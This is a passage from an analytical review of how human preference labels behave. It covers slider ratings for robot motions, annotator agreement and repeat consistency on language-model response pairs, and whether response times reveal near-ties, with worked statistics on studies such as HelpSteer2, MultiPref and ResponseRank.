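A system can ask people how strongly they prefer one motion to another instead of inferring it from their choices. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider from −1 (strongly prefer one motion) to 1 (strongly prefer the other), with 0 for no preference. They assumed that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward until the difference is large enough to count as a strong preference. Eighteen people in one experiment and 14 in another used the slider to train a robot arm to serve drinks.

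The slider answers predicted people's later answers better than a three-way choice between A, B and "About Equal" did, but people found the slider harder to use. They rated its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two experiments, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the choice. They were about equally satisfied with the motions the robot learned from the two methods.

Wilde and colleagues assumed that the slider's noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, based on a pilot with three people. If so, someone whose true preference is 0.35 puts the slider on the wrong side about 16% of the time, and someone at 0.7 does so about 2% of the time. Errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows, but this follows from the assumption of constant noise. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the high noise estimate means their model is inaccurate. A more direct test would be to repeat some pairs and check whether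 people reverse their preference more often when their first answer was near the middle of the slider.

### Repeated pairs

Few robot studies seem to repeat pairs or record response times, so the evidence that people are less consistent on near-ties in this setting is mostly indirect. Lyu and colleagues did both in their main experiment, in which 42 people each judged 105 different pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin, plus 10 repeats. Half used a standard interface that showed the two videos side by side. The other half used an interface that also marked important moments, such as collisions, and showed how unusual some features of each motion were.

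| | Standard interface | Added information |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Rated confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

People with the standard interface reversed 21% of their answers, which is within the 15% to 30% range that Loomes and colleagues report for lotteries. Adding information roughly halved this rate. Some reversals evidently occur because people see different things on different viewings, not because the motions are nearly equal in value.

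The improvement may have other causes too. The new interface started with pairs that differed clearly, so people could work out what they cared about. It also responded to each repeat by praising people for consistency or suggesting a break, which could have taught them to expect repeats and remember their answers. The difference in confidence could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that people with the standard interface knew they were less consistent.

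Ten repeats per person are too few to reliably identify who is inconsistent. If everyone had the same 79% chance of repeating an answer, individual scores would still have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, close to the observed 15. Lyu and colleagues report consistency for each group as a whole, not separately for pairs with small and large utility differences.

Some reversals may be changes of mind rather than noise. In the earlier interviews, one person said he had first thought it essential that the robot didn't knock a can over, because it might not be able to pick the can up again. He cared less about this after he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, so his answer to the same pair could have changed.

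### How viewing time hides decision time

People using the standard interface took about 12 seconds per pair, and the videos lasted up to 8 seconds. They could play both videos at once, but watching two 8-second videos in turn would take 16 seconds, before any time spent comparing them. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), participants had to click on three boxes to view three motions, which adds more time. Response time is therefore at least as long as viewing time, unless people answer before the videos end.

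This floor can hide the effect of a near-tie on response time. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, a tie takes about twice as long to decide as a choice with a drift rate of 2 (1.00 against 0.48 seconds). If people first watch for 8 seconds, the averages rise to 9.00 and 8.48 seconds, so the tie takes only 6% longer. If viewing times also vary by about 2 seconds from pair to pair, and we don't adjust for them, we would need roughly 130 pairs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

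Subtracting the length of the video from the response time helps only if people wait until the end to decide. Someone may reject a motion as soon as the robot hits something, in which case the response time depends on when the collision happens. A person who is unsure may replay both videos, which adds several seconds to a hard choice. Replays may be a better sign of a near-tie than the total time, though people also replay videos because they missed something.

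Viewing time can also depend on the utility difference. Many of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed cared about efficiency, which includes how long the robot takes. Slower motions make longer videos, so a pair with one fast and one very slow motion may be easy to choose between but have a long response time. Adjusting for video length could then remove part of the effect of utility difference along with the viewing time.

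Even in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, response times are hard to interpret. People got faster with practice, but those given the added information slowed down slightly near the end, when they compared more similar trajectories. The researchers suggest that these comparisons were harder, but fatigue could have had the same effect. The group with the added information also took longer than the other group and was more consistent, because it had more to look at. When interfaces differ, a longer response time can therefore reflect a better-informed answer rather than a closer choice.

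Static drawings avoid much of this problem. Tung and colleagues drew each route as arrows on a picture of the surroundings, so people could see both routes at once. Recording response times for these drawings, with some repeated pairs and a range of known reward gaps, would test the effect of utility difference much more directly than ratings of ease do. But it would work only for features a drawing can show, such as the route, and not for how smoothly the robot moves.

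## Annotator agreement and the quality gap between language-model responses

Developers often show the same pair of language-model responses to several annotators but rarely show it to the same annotator twice, so they don't know how often each person would give the same answer again. Disagreement between annotators does not necessarily mean that the two responses are about equally good, because each annotator might consistently prefer the same response.

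### From disagreement to a near-tie

That conclusion rests on three steps:

1. All annotators judge responses on one scale of quality, so each pair has a single utility difference that everyone shares.
2. Each judgment also contains noise, which matters more when the utility difference is small.
3. People therefore disagree most about near-ties, so disagreement is a sign of a near-tie.

Evidence from comparisons of lines, snacks and lotteries mostly supports step 2. Step 1 is weaker because people may want different things from a response.

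Suppose 100 annotators compare a short response with a long one. In an indifferent group, nobody cares about length and everyone picks at random. In a divided group, 50 people strongly prefer short responses and 50 strongly prefer long ones.

| | Indifferent group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the short response | About 50 | 50 |
| Agreement between two people | About 50% | About 50% |
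| Same choice when the pair comes up again | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

A developer can give the indifferent group either response without disappointing anyone, but either one will disappoint half of the divided group.

Most real groups will be somewhere in between. Let *p* be an annotator's chance of choosing the short response, which may differ from person to person, and let *m* be its average. Two different people agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Repeat consistency is the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², as in the earlier formula. The average of *p*² exceeds *m*² by the variance of *p*, and the same goes for 1 − *p*, so

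$$\text{repeat consistency} - \text{agreement between people} = 2 \times \text{variance of } p \text{ across people}$$

The variance is 0 in the indifferent group and 0.25 in the divided one, which gives the difference of 50 percentage points in the table. If people agree with one another 60% of the time and with themselves 75% of the time, noise alone would produce 25 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement between people, and lasting differences between them would account for the other 15. This assumes that people don't remember their first answer and haven't changed their minds.

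### How agreement changes with the gap

A **quality gap** is a measured proxy for the utility difference between two responses, such as the difference between their ratings. Some of the earliest evidence on how agreement depends on it comes from a 2020 dataset in which researchers and crowdworkers compared summaries of online posts. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, between a summary from a weaker model and one written by a person. If every researcher had the same chance of picking the better summary in every pair of the same difficulty, that chance would be 77% for the hardest comparisons and 89% for the easiest.

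The difficulty of these comparisons depends on where the summaries came from, not on the votes, so the result isn't circular. But it covers only two kinds of comparison, and human and model summaries may differ in style as well as quality. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that few held firm opposite views, although people may also give way in a discussion.

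Gooding and Mansoor call the gap in quality between two responses the "quality differential" and argue that it strongly influences agreement. They illustrate this with two comparisons, one on which annotators split 11 to 11 and one on which all 22 chose the same summary. But in their experiments they sorted pairs by agreement and didn't measure quality separately. An 11–11 vote could come from either of the imagined groups.

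They also trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The model trained only on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate. The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained only on high-agreement pairs. Metcalf and colleagues found something similar for two of their three simulated movements. Low-agreement pairs may be poor training data on their own, but discarding them all can also reduce accuracy.

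The larger HelpSteer2 dataset allows a more detailed comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has about 12,000 pairs of responses, each rated by three to five annotators. The annotators, about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States, rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons. After rating both responses, annotators said which was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The degree they chose is the **stated strength**, the annotator's own report of how much better the chosen response is. Annotators couldn't call the responses equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

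The strength of preference that annotators reported closely followed the difference in their ratings (correlation 0.90). Slight preferences most often corresponded to a difference of one point, and 93% of strong preferences corresponded to a difference of three or four. But annotators had rated the responses just before comparing them, so they may simply have been keeping their answers consistent.

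The same data show how agreement changes with the quality gap. Wang and colleagues coded preferences from −3 to 3 and kept the three closest answers for each pair. They removed the 10% of pairs in which even these answers were more than two points apart, and averaged the rest. In 22% of the remaining pairs, the average rounded to zero. Because the widest disagreements had been removed, an average can round to zero only when annotators slightly prefer different responses, as with scores of −1, −1 and 1.

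Calculated from the reported percentages, the rates at which this happened were 55% for pairs with equal ratings and only about 10% for pairs whose ratings differed by a point or more. Annotators therefore agreed much more often when the gap in ratings was larger.

We should expect this if disagreement comes from near-ties, but the rating gap is a flawed test because averaging ratings over people who disagree tends to make the gap small, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Suppose two annotators give response A a 5 and response B a 1, and two others do the reverse. Both responses average 3, so the gap is zero and the pair looks like a near-tie, although every annotator has a strong preference. Wang and colleagues had also removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most widely, which are the most likely to involve split opinion.

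These removals make a dataset look much more reliable. Researchers often summarize agreement with **kappa**, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Wang and colleagues used a version that penalizes opposite strong preferences more heavily than opposite slight ones. Their kappa was 0.49 for the raw comparisons and 0.88 after they removed outlying answers, the widest disagreements and the pairs that averaged zero.

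### Strong preferences on both sides

If annotators state how strongly they prefer one response, researchers may be able to tell a near-tie from a split opinion without asking anyone twice. Indifferent annotators should report ties or slight preferences, while annotators with opposite tastes should report strong preferences for different responses.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. In MultiPref, 189 annotators chose a response or called a tie, and said whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's ratings don't include strength of preference, so the researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

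They called preferences "diverging" if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, weighted by size of disagreement | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences for both responses | 11% | 15% |

Some of the diverging pairs could still be near-ties, such as when one annotator found A significantly better and another found B slightly better. The pairs in the last row are harder to explain that way, because some annotators thought A was significantly better and others thought the same of B. Some of these disagreements are mistakes rather than split opinions, since an annotator who misses a factual error may strongly prefer the wrong response. But in HelpSteer2, the 15% of pairs with significant preferences on both sides isn't far below the 22% in which Wang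 and colleagues found slight preferences on both sides. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions, but it suggests that near-ties and split opinions are both common.

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

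| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other uses 53 words to say that the choice depends on the person's taste. Some people would want the list, and others would find it tiresome.

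Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error seems too strong. Before looking for causes, they set aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, which removed many of the near-ties. They also inferred the causes from the text of the responses rather than asking the annotators. If one response is much longer, length may well have influenced the votes, but this doesn't show that the same people always prefer long responses. Someone may want detail on one occasion and brevity on another. Showing a lasting difference in taste would require checking whether each annotator favors the same kind of response across many pairs, or showing annotators some pairs twice.

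Their tests of reward models are better evidence that disagreement doesn't always mean a near-tie. If it did, a reward model should give similar scores to two responses that people disagree about. The researchers trained a model to predict HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the average difference between its two scores on new pairs:

| How annotators had judged the pair | Average difference in predicted score |
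|---|---|
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences for both responses | 1.34 |
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |

The model gave smaller differences to pairs that annotators agreed were tied, so it could detect some near-ties. But it predicted a fairly clear winner for pairs on which annotators had strong opposite preferences. None of the models that gave each response a single score did better than chance at identifying these strongly disputed pairs by their small score differences. When a strongly disputed pair was compared with another pair, the disputed pair had the smaller difference only 40% to 49% of the time.

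These scores are a crude measure of quality, since the models matched annotators' choices only about two thirds of the time. Models that also predicted how much people's opinions of each response would vary were somewhat better at finding disputed pairs, at 55% to 65%. The second number lets these models distinguish a near-tie, where the two responses have similar averages and little variation, from a split opinion, where people's views of the responses vary a lot.

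### When a tie counts as disagreement

Allowing ties creates another kind of disagreement. Two annotators who both find response A slightly better will give different labels if one says so and the other calls it a tie. In the formula for "About Equal" answers to robot comparisons, they would differ only in δ, the smallest difference they are willing to report.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to judge 120 pairs of answers from language models and left out one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both people picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. This would mean about 84% agreement if they chose each side equally often.

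The 63% is only nine percentage points higher than random answers would produce. The annotators called a tie 23% of the time. If they had answered at random with that rate of ties, and otherwise chosen each side equally often, 54% of their disagreements would have been between a tie and a choice. The high agreement when both picked a side is better evidence that these five people had similar standards. But the study had only five annotators and 20 prompts from a single source, so opposite choices may be more common with other groups and questions.

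Whether annotators can call a tie also affects comparisons of agreement rates between datasets. The direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, so two indifferent annotators each had to choose one response and often disagreed. In MultiPref, they could both have called a tie, which counts as agreement. A low agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers were allowed.

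### The same people in two formats

Comparing each person's repeated judgments is the most direct way to find out whether disagreements between people come from noise or lasting differences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did something close to this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses, two students per pair. Each student rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same responses directly. The researchers then worked out which response each student's ratings favored.

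| | Same label | Opposite responses preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, direct comparisons | 59% | 19% |
| Two students, ratings | 54% | 14% |
| One student, ratings against direct comparison | 60% | 12% |

The labels were "A", "B" and "no preference". The students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with one another. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from noise or from the change of format, because if it had come mostly from lasting differences in taste, the students should have agreed with themselves much more often than with one another.

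The result probably understates how consistent the students were, because rating a response by itself is a different task from comparing it with another. A student might give two good responses a 4 each and still prefer one when they are side by side. In HelpSteer2, 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings had a consistent preference for one response. Students on the same course may also have more similar tastes than members of the public do.

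Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students disagreed on different pairs in the two formats. The correlation between a pair's disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2, and they concluded that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format. If so, it is hard to attribute the disagreement to near-ties, which should produce disagreement in both formats.

But we should expect a low correlation when only two people judge each pair. Suppose half the pairs are near-ties on which two people disagree 50% of the time, and the other half are easy pairs on which they disagree 10% of the time. Even if the same pairs are near-ties in both formats, the correlation between disagreements is only 0.19. Two students will often agree on a near-tie by chance, so whether they agree on any one pair is a poor measure of how ambiguous it is. The correlation that Dsouza and Kovatchev found is therefore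 compatible with many near-ties.

### A repeat test after three days

In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small, direct test of whether people repeat their judgments. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses, but it had access to personal information about the participant for only one of them. Participants could say that either response was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

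| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were more consistent when they had stated a stronger preference, as we should expect if stated strength reflects utility difference. But the numbers are small. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

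$$\sqrt{\frac{0.586 \times 0.414}{29} + \frac{0.739 \times 0.261}{46}} \approx 0.112$$

The difference is 15.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 37, so the true difference could be zero or more than twice the estimate. This calculation treats the 75 answers as independent, but they came from only ten people, some of whom may be more consistent than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would require roughly 320 repeated judgments, in the same proportions.

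The rates also depend on how the researchers counted ties. All 75 pairs had originally received a "slightly" or "much" answer. A participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent, so some of the inconsistent answers may be ties rather than reversals. In the study's main data, 18% of answers were ties. Someone who gave ties at that rate and otherwise picked at random would prefer the same response again 41% of the time. The 58.6% rate for slight preferences is therefore further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

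Counting ties this way may also exaggerate the difference between slight and strong preferences. "About the same" is one step on the scale from "slightly better" but two steps from "much better". If ties were more common after slight preferences, part of the 15-point difference would come from ties rather than from participants reversing their preference.

The researchers cited the low consistency of slight preferences as a reason to use only the "much better" answers when they built and tested their reward model. Dropping the slight preferences may have been sensible, but the consistency test is weak support for it. The test also can't show how much annotators disagree because of lasting differences between them, since each participant judged responses to their own questions. A developer could measure both consistency and lasting disagreement by showing several annotators the same ordinary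 set of pairs twice.

### Labels without a stable preference

Annotators may disagree because they are close to indifferent or because they want different things, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some have no preference to report. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their answers at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes" and distinguish them from preferences that people form on the spot, which may depend on whatever they happen to notice.

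The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses, for cases where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

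This shows that people sometimes give very different ratings to the same text, but it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers classified only inconsistent cases, and 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges that few people would have a strong opinion about. They also had to guess what annotators were thinking from the content of the exchange.

Wording also seems to affect ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65, so the wording shifted people's ratings in a particular direction.

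They also report that annotators with more inconsistent ratings judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on average. But they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme. By this measure, someone who rates every question about self-harm as dangerous is more consistent than someone who separates safe questions from dangerous ones. The finding may therefore reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts more than whether they have real preferences.

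The best reply to the argument is that the standard noise models already allow for weak or absent preferences. If an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, each label is a noisy sign of a mild preference, and a reward model can learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many labels. The reply also covers annotators with no opinion, who behave as if their utility difference were zero. Their choices should split about evenly, and with enough of these choices a reward model will learn to give the two responses similar scores.

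People may also look less consistent when they rate single responses than when they compare two, because the effect of a generous mood cancels out in a comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than giving an opinion on an abstract question.

This reply works only if the answers of people without a preference vary at random. If the wording of a prompt pushes many of them toward the same answer, as it seems to have done with the reactor prompts, their choices won't split evenly, and more labels would make the reward model more confident about a difference that nobody cares about.

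Repeating pairs also can't fully distinguish a person who likes two responses equally from one who has no opinion of either, because both people may choose at random and so be about 50% consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that they are unsure or can't judge. Offering this answer separately from a tie would help to tell the two people apart, if annotators use it honestly and don't lose pay for doing so.

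## How long annotators take over language-model responses

In the laboratory, people took about a second longer to choose between gambles when they would later reverse their choice. An annotator who compares two language-model responses may spend over a minute reading them, so a difference of a second or even several seconds could easily go unnoticed. The evidence so far suggests that annotators' response times contain some information about near-ties, but too little to be useful as developers usually record them.

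### Ranking one annotator's answers by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether response times could improve a reward model. Their method doesn't need a formula that links time to utility difference. It assumes only that when the same annotator answers two similar comparisons, the faster answer usually reflects the stronger preference. It works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons so that each group has one annotator and texts of similar length.
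2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward differences (chosen response minus rejected response) make these rankings as probable as possible.

For a group of two comparisons, the probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

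where *s*₁ is the reward difference for the faster answer and *s*₂ the one for the slower answer. The 1 in each denominator comes from the dummy entry. If *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, the probability is 0.49. If they are the other way round, it is 0.22, so training favors a larger difference for the faster answer. The dummy entry pushes both differences above zero, which means that the model also learns which response the annotator chose. With only one comparison in a group, the expression reduces to the logistic formula.

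To test the method, Kaufmann and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to generate 50 choices and response times for five simulated annotators whose speeds differed widely. A reward model trained on choices alone predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly. Adding response times raised this to 77.7% when the researchers ranked each annotator's answers separately, but lowered it to 69.9% when they ranked everyone's answers together. The simulated annotators had a constant non-decision time, so the test did not account for variation in reading time.

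### Real times from MultiPref

The researchers then used real annotations from MultiPref, the dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They trained reward models on one randomly drawn judgment per pair and compared several signals of how strong the preference was. The table shows accuracy on new MultiPref pairs and the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. Except where noted, they trained the models for three passes through the data.

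| Signal used for ranking | New MultiPref pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| None, two passes through the data | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Random numbers | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | 75.4% (half the data) | 55.6% |

Response times did about as well as random numbers on both tests. On new MultiPref pairs, using either one beat the three-pass model without a signal, but the times can't be the reason, since random numbers gave nearly the same improvement. Kaufmann and colleagues think learning to rank reduces overfitting, which would also explain why stopping after two passes helped. On RewardBench 2, using response times was about five percentage points worse than ignoring them.

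Agreement helped on both tests, so the method can benefit from a good signal. But agreement costs more to collect than response time, because several people have to judge each pair. A developer who has paid for four judgments could also use them in other ways.

Response times could still contain information even though they failed in training, because the method can do worse than ignoring strength altogether if the signal is too noisy. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores among the pairs, the model was worse than the one trained on choices alone. Rankings of only two comparisons were more robust, so they used these for response times, but a weak signal could still have made the model worse.

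For the typical annotator, response time had a correlation of +0.47 with text length and −0.08 with consensus, a score for how strongly the four annotators favored the same response. If we pick two of an annotator's comparisons at random, the one with more text takes longer about two thirds of the time, while the one with higher consensus is faster only about 53% of the time, ignoring ties.

Part of even that small correlation comes from length. Annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts (correlation −0.07), so long texts had both slower answers and lower consensus. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable gives

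$$\frac{-0.08 - (0.47)(-0.07)}{\sqrt{(1-0.47^2)(1-0.07^2)}} \approx -0.05$$

which matches what Kaufmann and colleagues found when they compared texts of similar length.

The true link between response time and near-ties could be stronger than this for two reasons. First, the logged time covered more than the choice. MultiPref's annotators also rated how helpful, truthful and harmless the responses were, said how strong their preference was, and justified their answers. Someone who found the choice easy may have had more to write about it. Second, consensus is a poor measure of one person's utility difference when tastes differ. If an annotator with a strong preference quickly chooses the response that the other three reject, that fast answer weakens the measured link.

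### Tracing how annotators read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded the reading itself. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of helpful and unhelpful chatbot replies and had three people judge each pair. The 300 participants saw blurred text and had to move the mouse over it to reveal the words. A typical item had 84 words of prompt and 272 words of responses. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, therefore shows which parts each person read, in what order and for how long.

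| | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between prompt and responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Reading time per word is a better measure than total time because it largely removes the effect of length. Annotators who disagreed were 7% slower, or about six seconds for two responses of average length. We would expect a slowdown if disagreement partly reflects near-ties. But this one appears to be only about a tenth of the standard deviation across readings, judging from the reported test statistic and the number of annotators. Responses that are hard to understand could also explain the link between disagreement and slower reading, because they slow people down and lead to different interpretations.

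Annotators who disagreed also went back and forth between the two responses more often, as people might when undecided. Yet annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Both can be true because people re-read for different reasons. Annotators returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%, and those who re-read anything usually finished on the response they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. Checking a decision and struggling to reach one both take longer, so total time combines a behavior associated with agreement and one associated with disagreement.

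Similarity between the responses didn't predict re-reading. This is weak evidence against the idea that pairs closer in value take more work, because the researchers used a language model to measure similarity of meaning, not closeness in value. Two recipes may be almost identical except that one has a dangerous amount of salt, while a joke and a serious explanation may be equally good answers.

The blurred text also changed the task. Some pilot participants said it slowed them down, and having to move the mouse may have discouraged annotators from looking at a response again. The differences between annotators are still informative, but the reading times are probably longer than normal.

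### Where people stop reading

PreferRead's annotators covered only about 55% of the words in the responses, so subtracting an estimated time for reading every word may not recover decision time. Some skipping is normal, since readers barely look at words such as "a" and "the", but the annotators also skipped more words toward the end of a response. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, so people evidently often decide before they finish reading.

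Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory and found that they skipped about half the words in chatbot responses. Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, though the difference was small. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, so some participants may have disagreed with them.

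By contrast, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, report that people tend to spend more time on the response they like. Fifty-nine online workers chatted with language models while the website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A model that used these recordings predicted their choices between two responses with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. Both results can be true, because someone may read more of a good response but read each sentence of a bad one more slowly.

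Time spent on one response can therefore help to show *which* response a person prefers, but this makes the total time harder to interpret as a sign of how *strongly* they prefer it. When the choice is clear, the total can be short because a terrible first sentence made someone abandon a response, or long because an excellent response kept them reading to the end. Chang and colleagues also found that some people read steadily, some went back over earlier passages and some barely read at all.

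### An example in seconds

Reading speed gives a rough idea of how much of an annotator's response time is spent deciding. *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which people chose between programming hints, cites an average of 238 words per minute for nonfiction, or about four words per second. Suppose an annotator reads at that speed, then takes 12 seconds to decide a near-tie and 6 seconds to decide a clear case. All the numbers in the table are invented.

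| Pair | Words read | Reading | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses, near-tie | 120 | 30 s | 12 s | 42 s |
| Long responses, clear choice | 400 | 100 s | 6 s | 106 s |
| Long responses, clear choice, one abandoned early | 240 | 60 s | 6 s | 66 s |
| Long responses, near-tie | 400 | 100 s | 12 s | 112 s |

The near-tie between short responses took the least total time, although the person spent twice as long deciding on it as on either clear choice. Ranking the four answers by speed would make the near-tie look like the strongest preference.

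Comparing only the long pairs helps, but the third pair has as much text as the second and still takes 40 seconds less, because the person stopped reading. Adjusting for the number of words on the screen can't remove this difference. In the *Howzat?* study, people took longer when the two hints had more words in total, but they probably didn't read most of the hints in full.

Even if the person reads everything, the 6-second difference between the second and fourth pairs is hard to detect. Suppose half of all long pairs are near-ties, and reading time varies with a standard deviation of 20 seconds because some texts are denser than others. The correlation between total time and being a near-tie is then only about 0.15, even if we ignore variation in decision time. If we don't know which pairs are near-ties and use consensus instead, and consensus has a correlation of −0.4 with being a near-tie,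 the expected correlation between time and consensus is about −0.06. If annotators also give ratings and write justifications, and the time this takes varies with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the correlation weakens to about −0.03.

The weak correlations in MultiPref are therefore compatible with annotators taking twice as long to decide near-ties, but we would also expect weak correlations if closeness in value had almost no effect on decision time.

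Differences between annotators add more noise. Someone who reads six words per second would finish the long near-tie in about 79 seconds, well before the first annotator finishes the long clear choice. Grouping by annotator removes this noise only if each person's speed is stable. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labeled attempts at social influence took 6.56 minutes per text in the first round and 5.86 in a repeated round. That 42-second drop is much larger than the difference in decision time in the example.

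The relationship between response time and reliability may also not be linear. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that annotators took about two and a half minutes on average to score model responses. Large disagreements often came with very short times, when someone gave several responses the same score, or with times above 1,000 seconds, when the person may have lost concentration. If both very fast and very slow answers are unreliable, a correlation will partly miss the pattern, and a method that treats the fastest answers as the strongest preferences will give the most weight to some of the least reliable labels.

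Methods based on the drift-diffusion model give distorted estimates if they count reading time, or any other non-decision time, as decision time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats the whole response time as decision time and divides average choices by average times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also assumes that annotators follow the drift-diffusion model, each with their own utilities. Suppose annotators choose the better response 60% of the time in the short near-tie and 98% of the time in the long clear pair, which fits decision times of 12 and 6 seconds. Dividing the mean choices (0.2 and 0.96) by decision time gives a preference 9.6 times as strong in the clear pair as in the near-tie, but dividing them by total time gives one only 1.9 times as strong.

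### What a cleaner measurement would log

A better log would record separate events instead of a single total:

- when the prompt and each response appear, and when the annotator first reaches the end of each response;
- how long each response is visible, and how far the annotator scrolls;
- each switch between the responses after the annotator has looked at both;
- when the annotator chooses, before any other ratings or written explanations;
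- periods without activity, and the position of the pair in the session.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues came close to this by showing the prompt, the two responses and the final choice on separate screens. Chang and colleagues showed both responses on one screen, but estimated when people were reviewing them and excluded time spent annotating or typing the next question.

Separate screens don't completely isolate decision time. Someone who notices a serious error while reading the second response has already decided before the choice screen appears. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' participants also rated each response before choosing, so on the last step they may have done little more than remember which rating was higher. A short time on the choice screen may therefore mean that the choice was easy or that the person had made it earlier.

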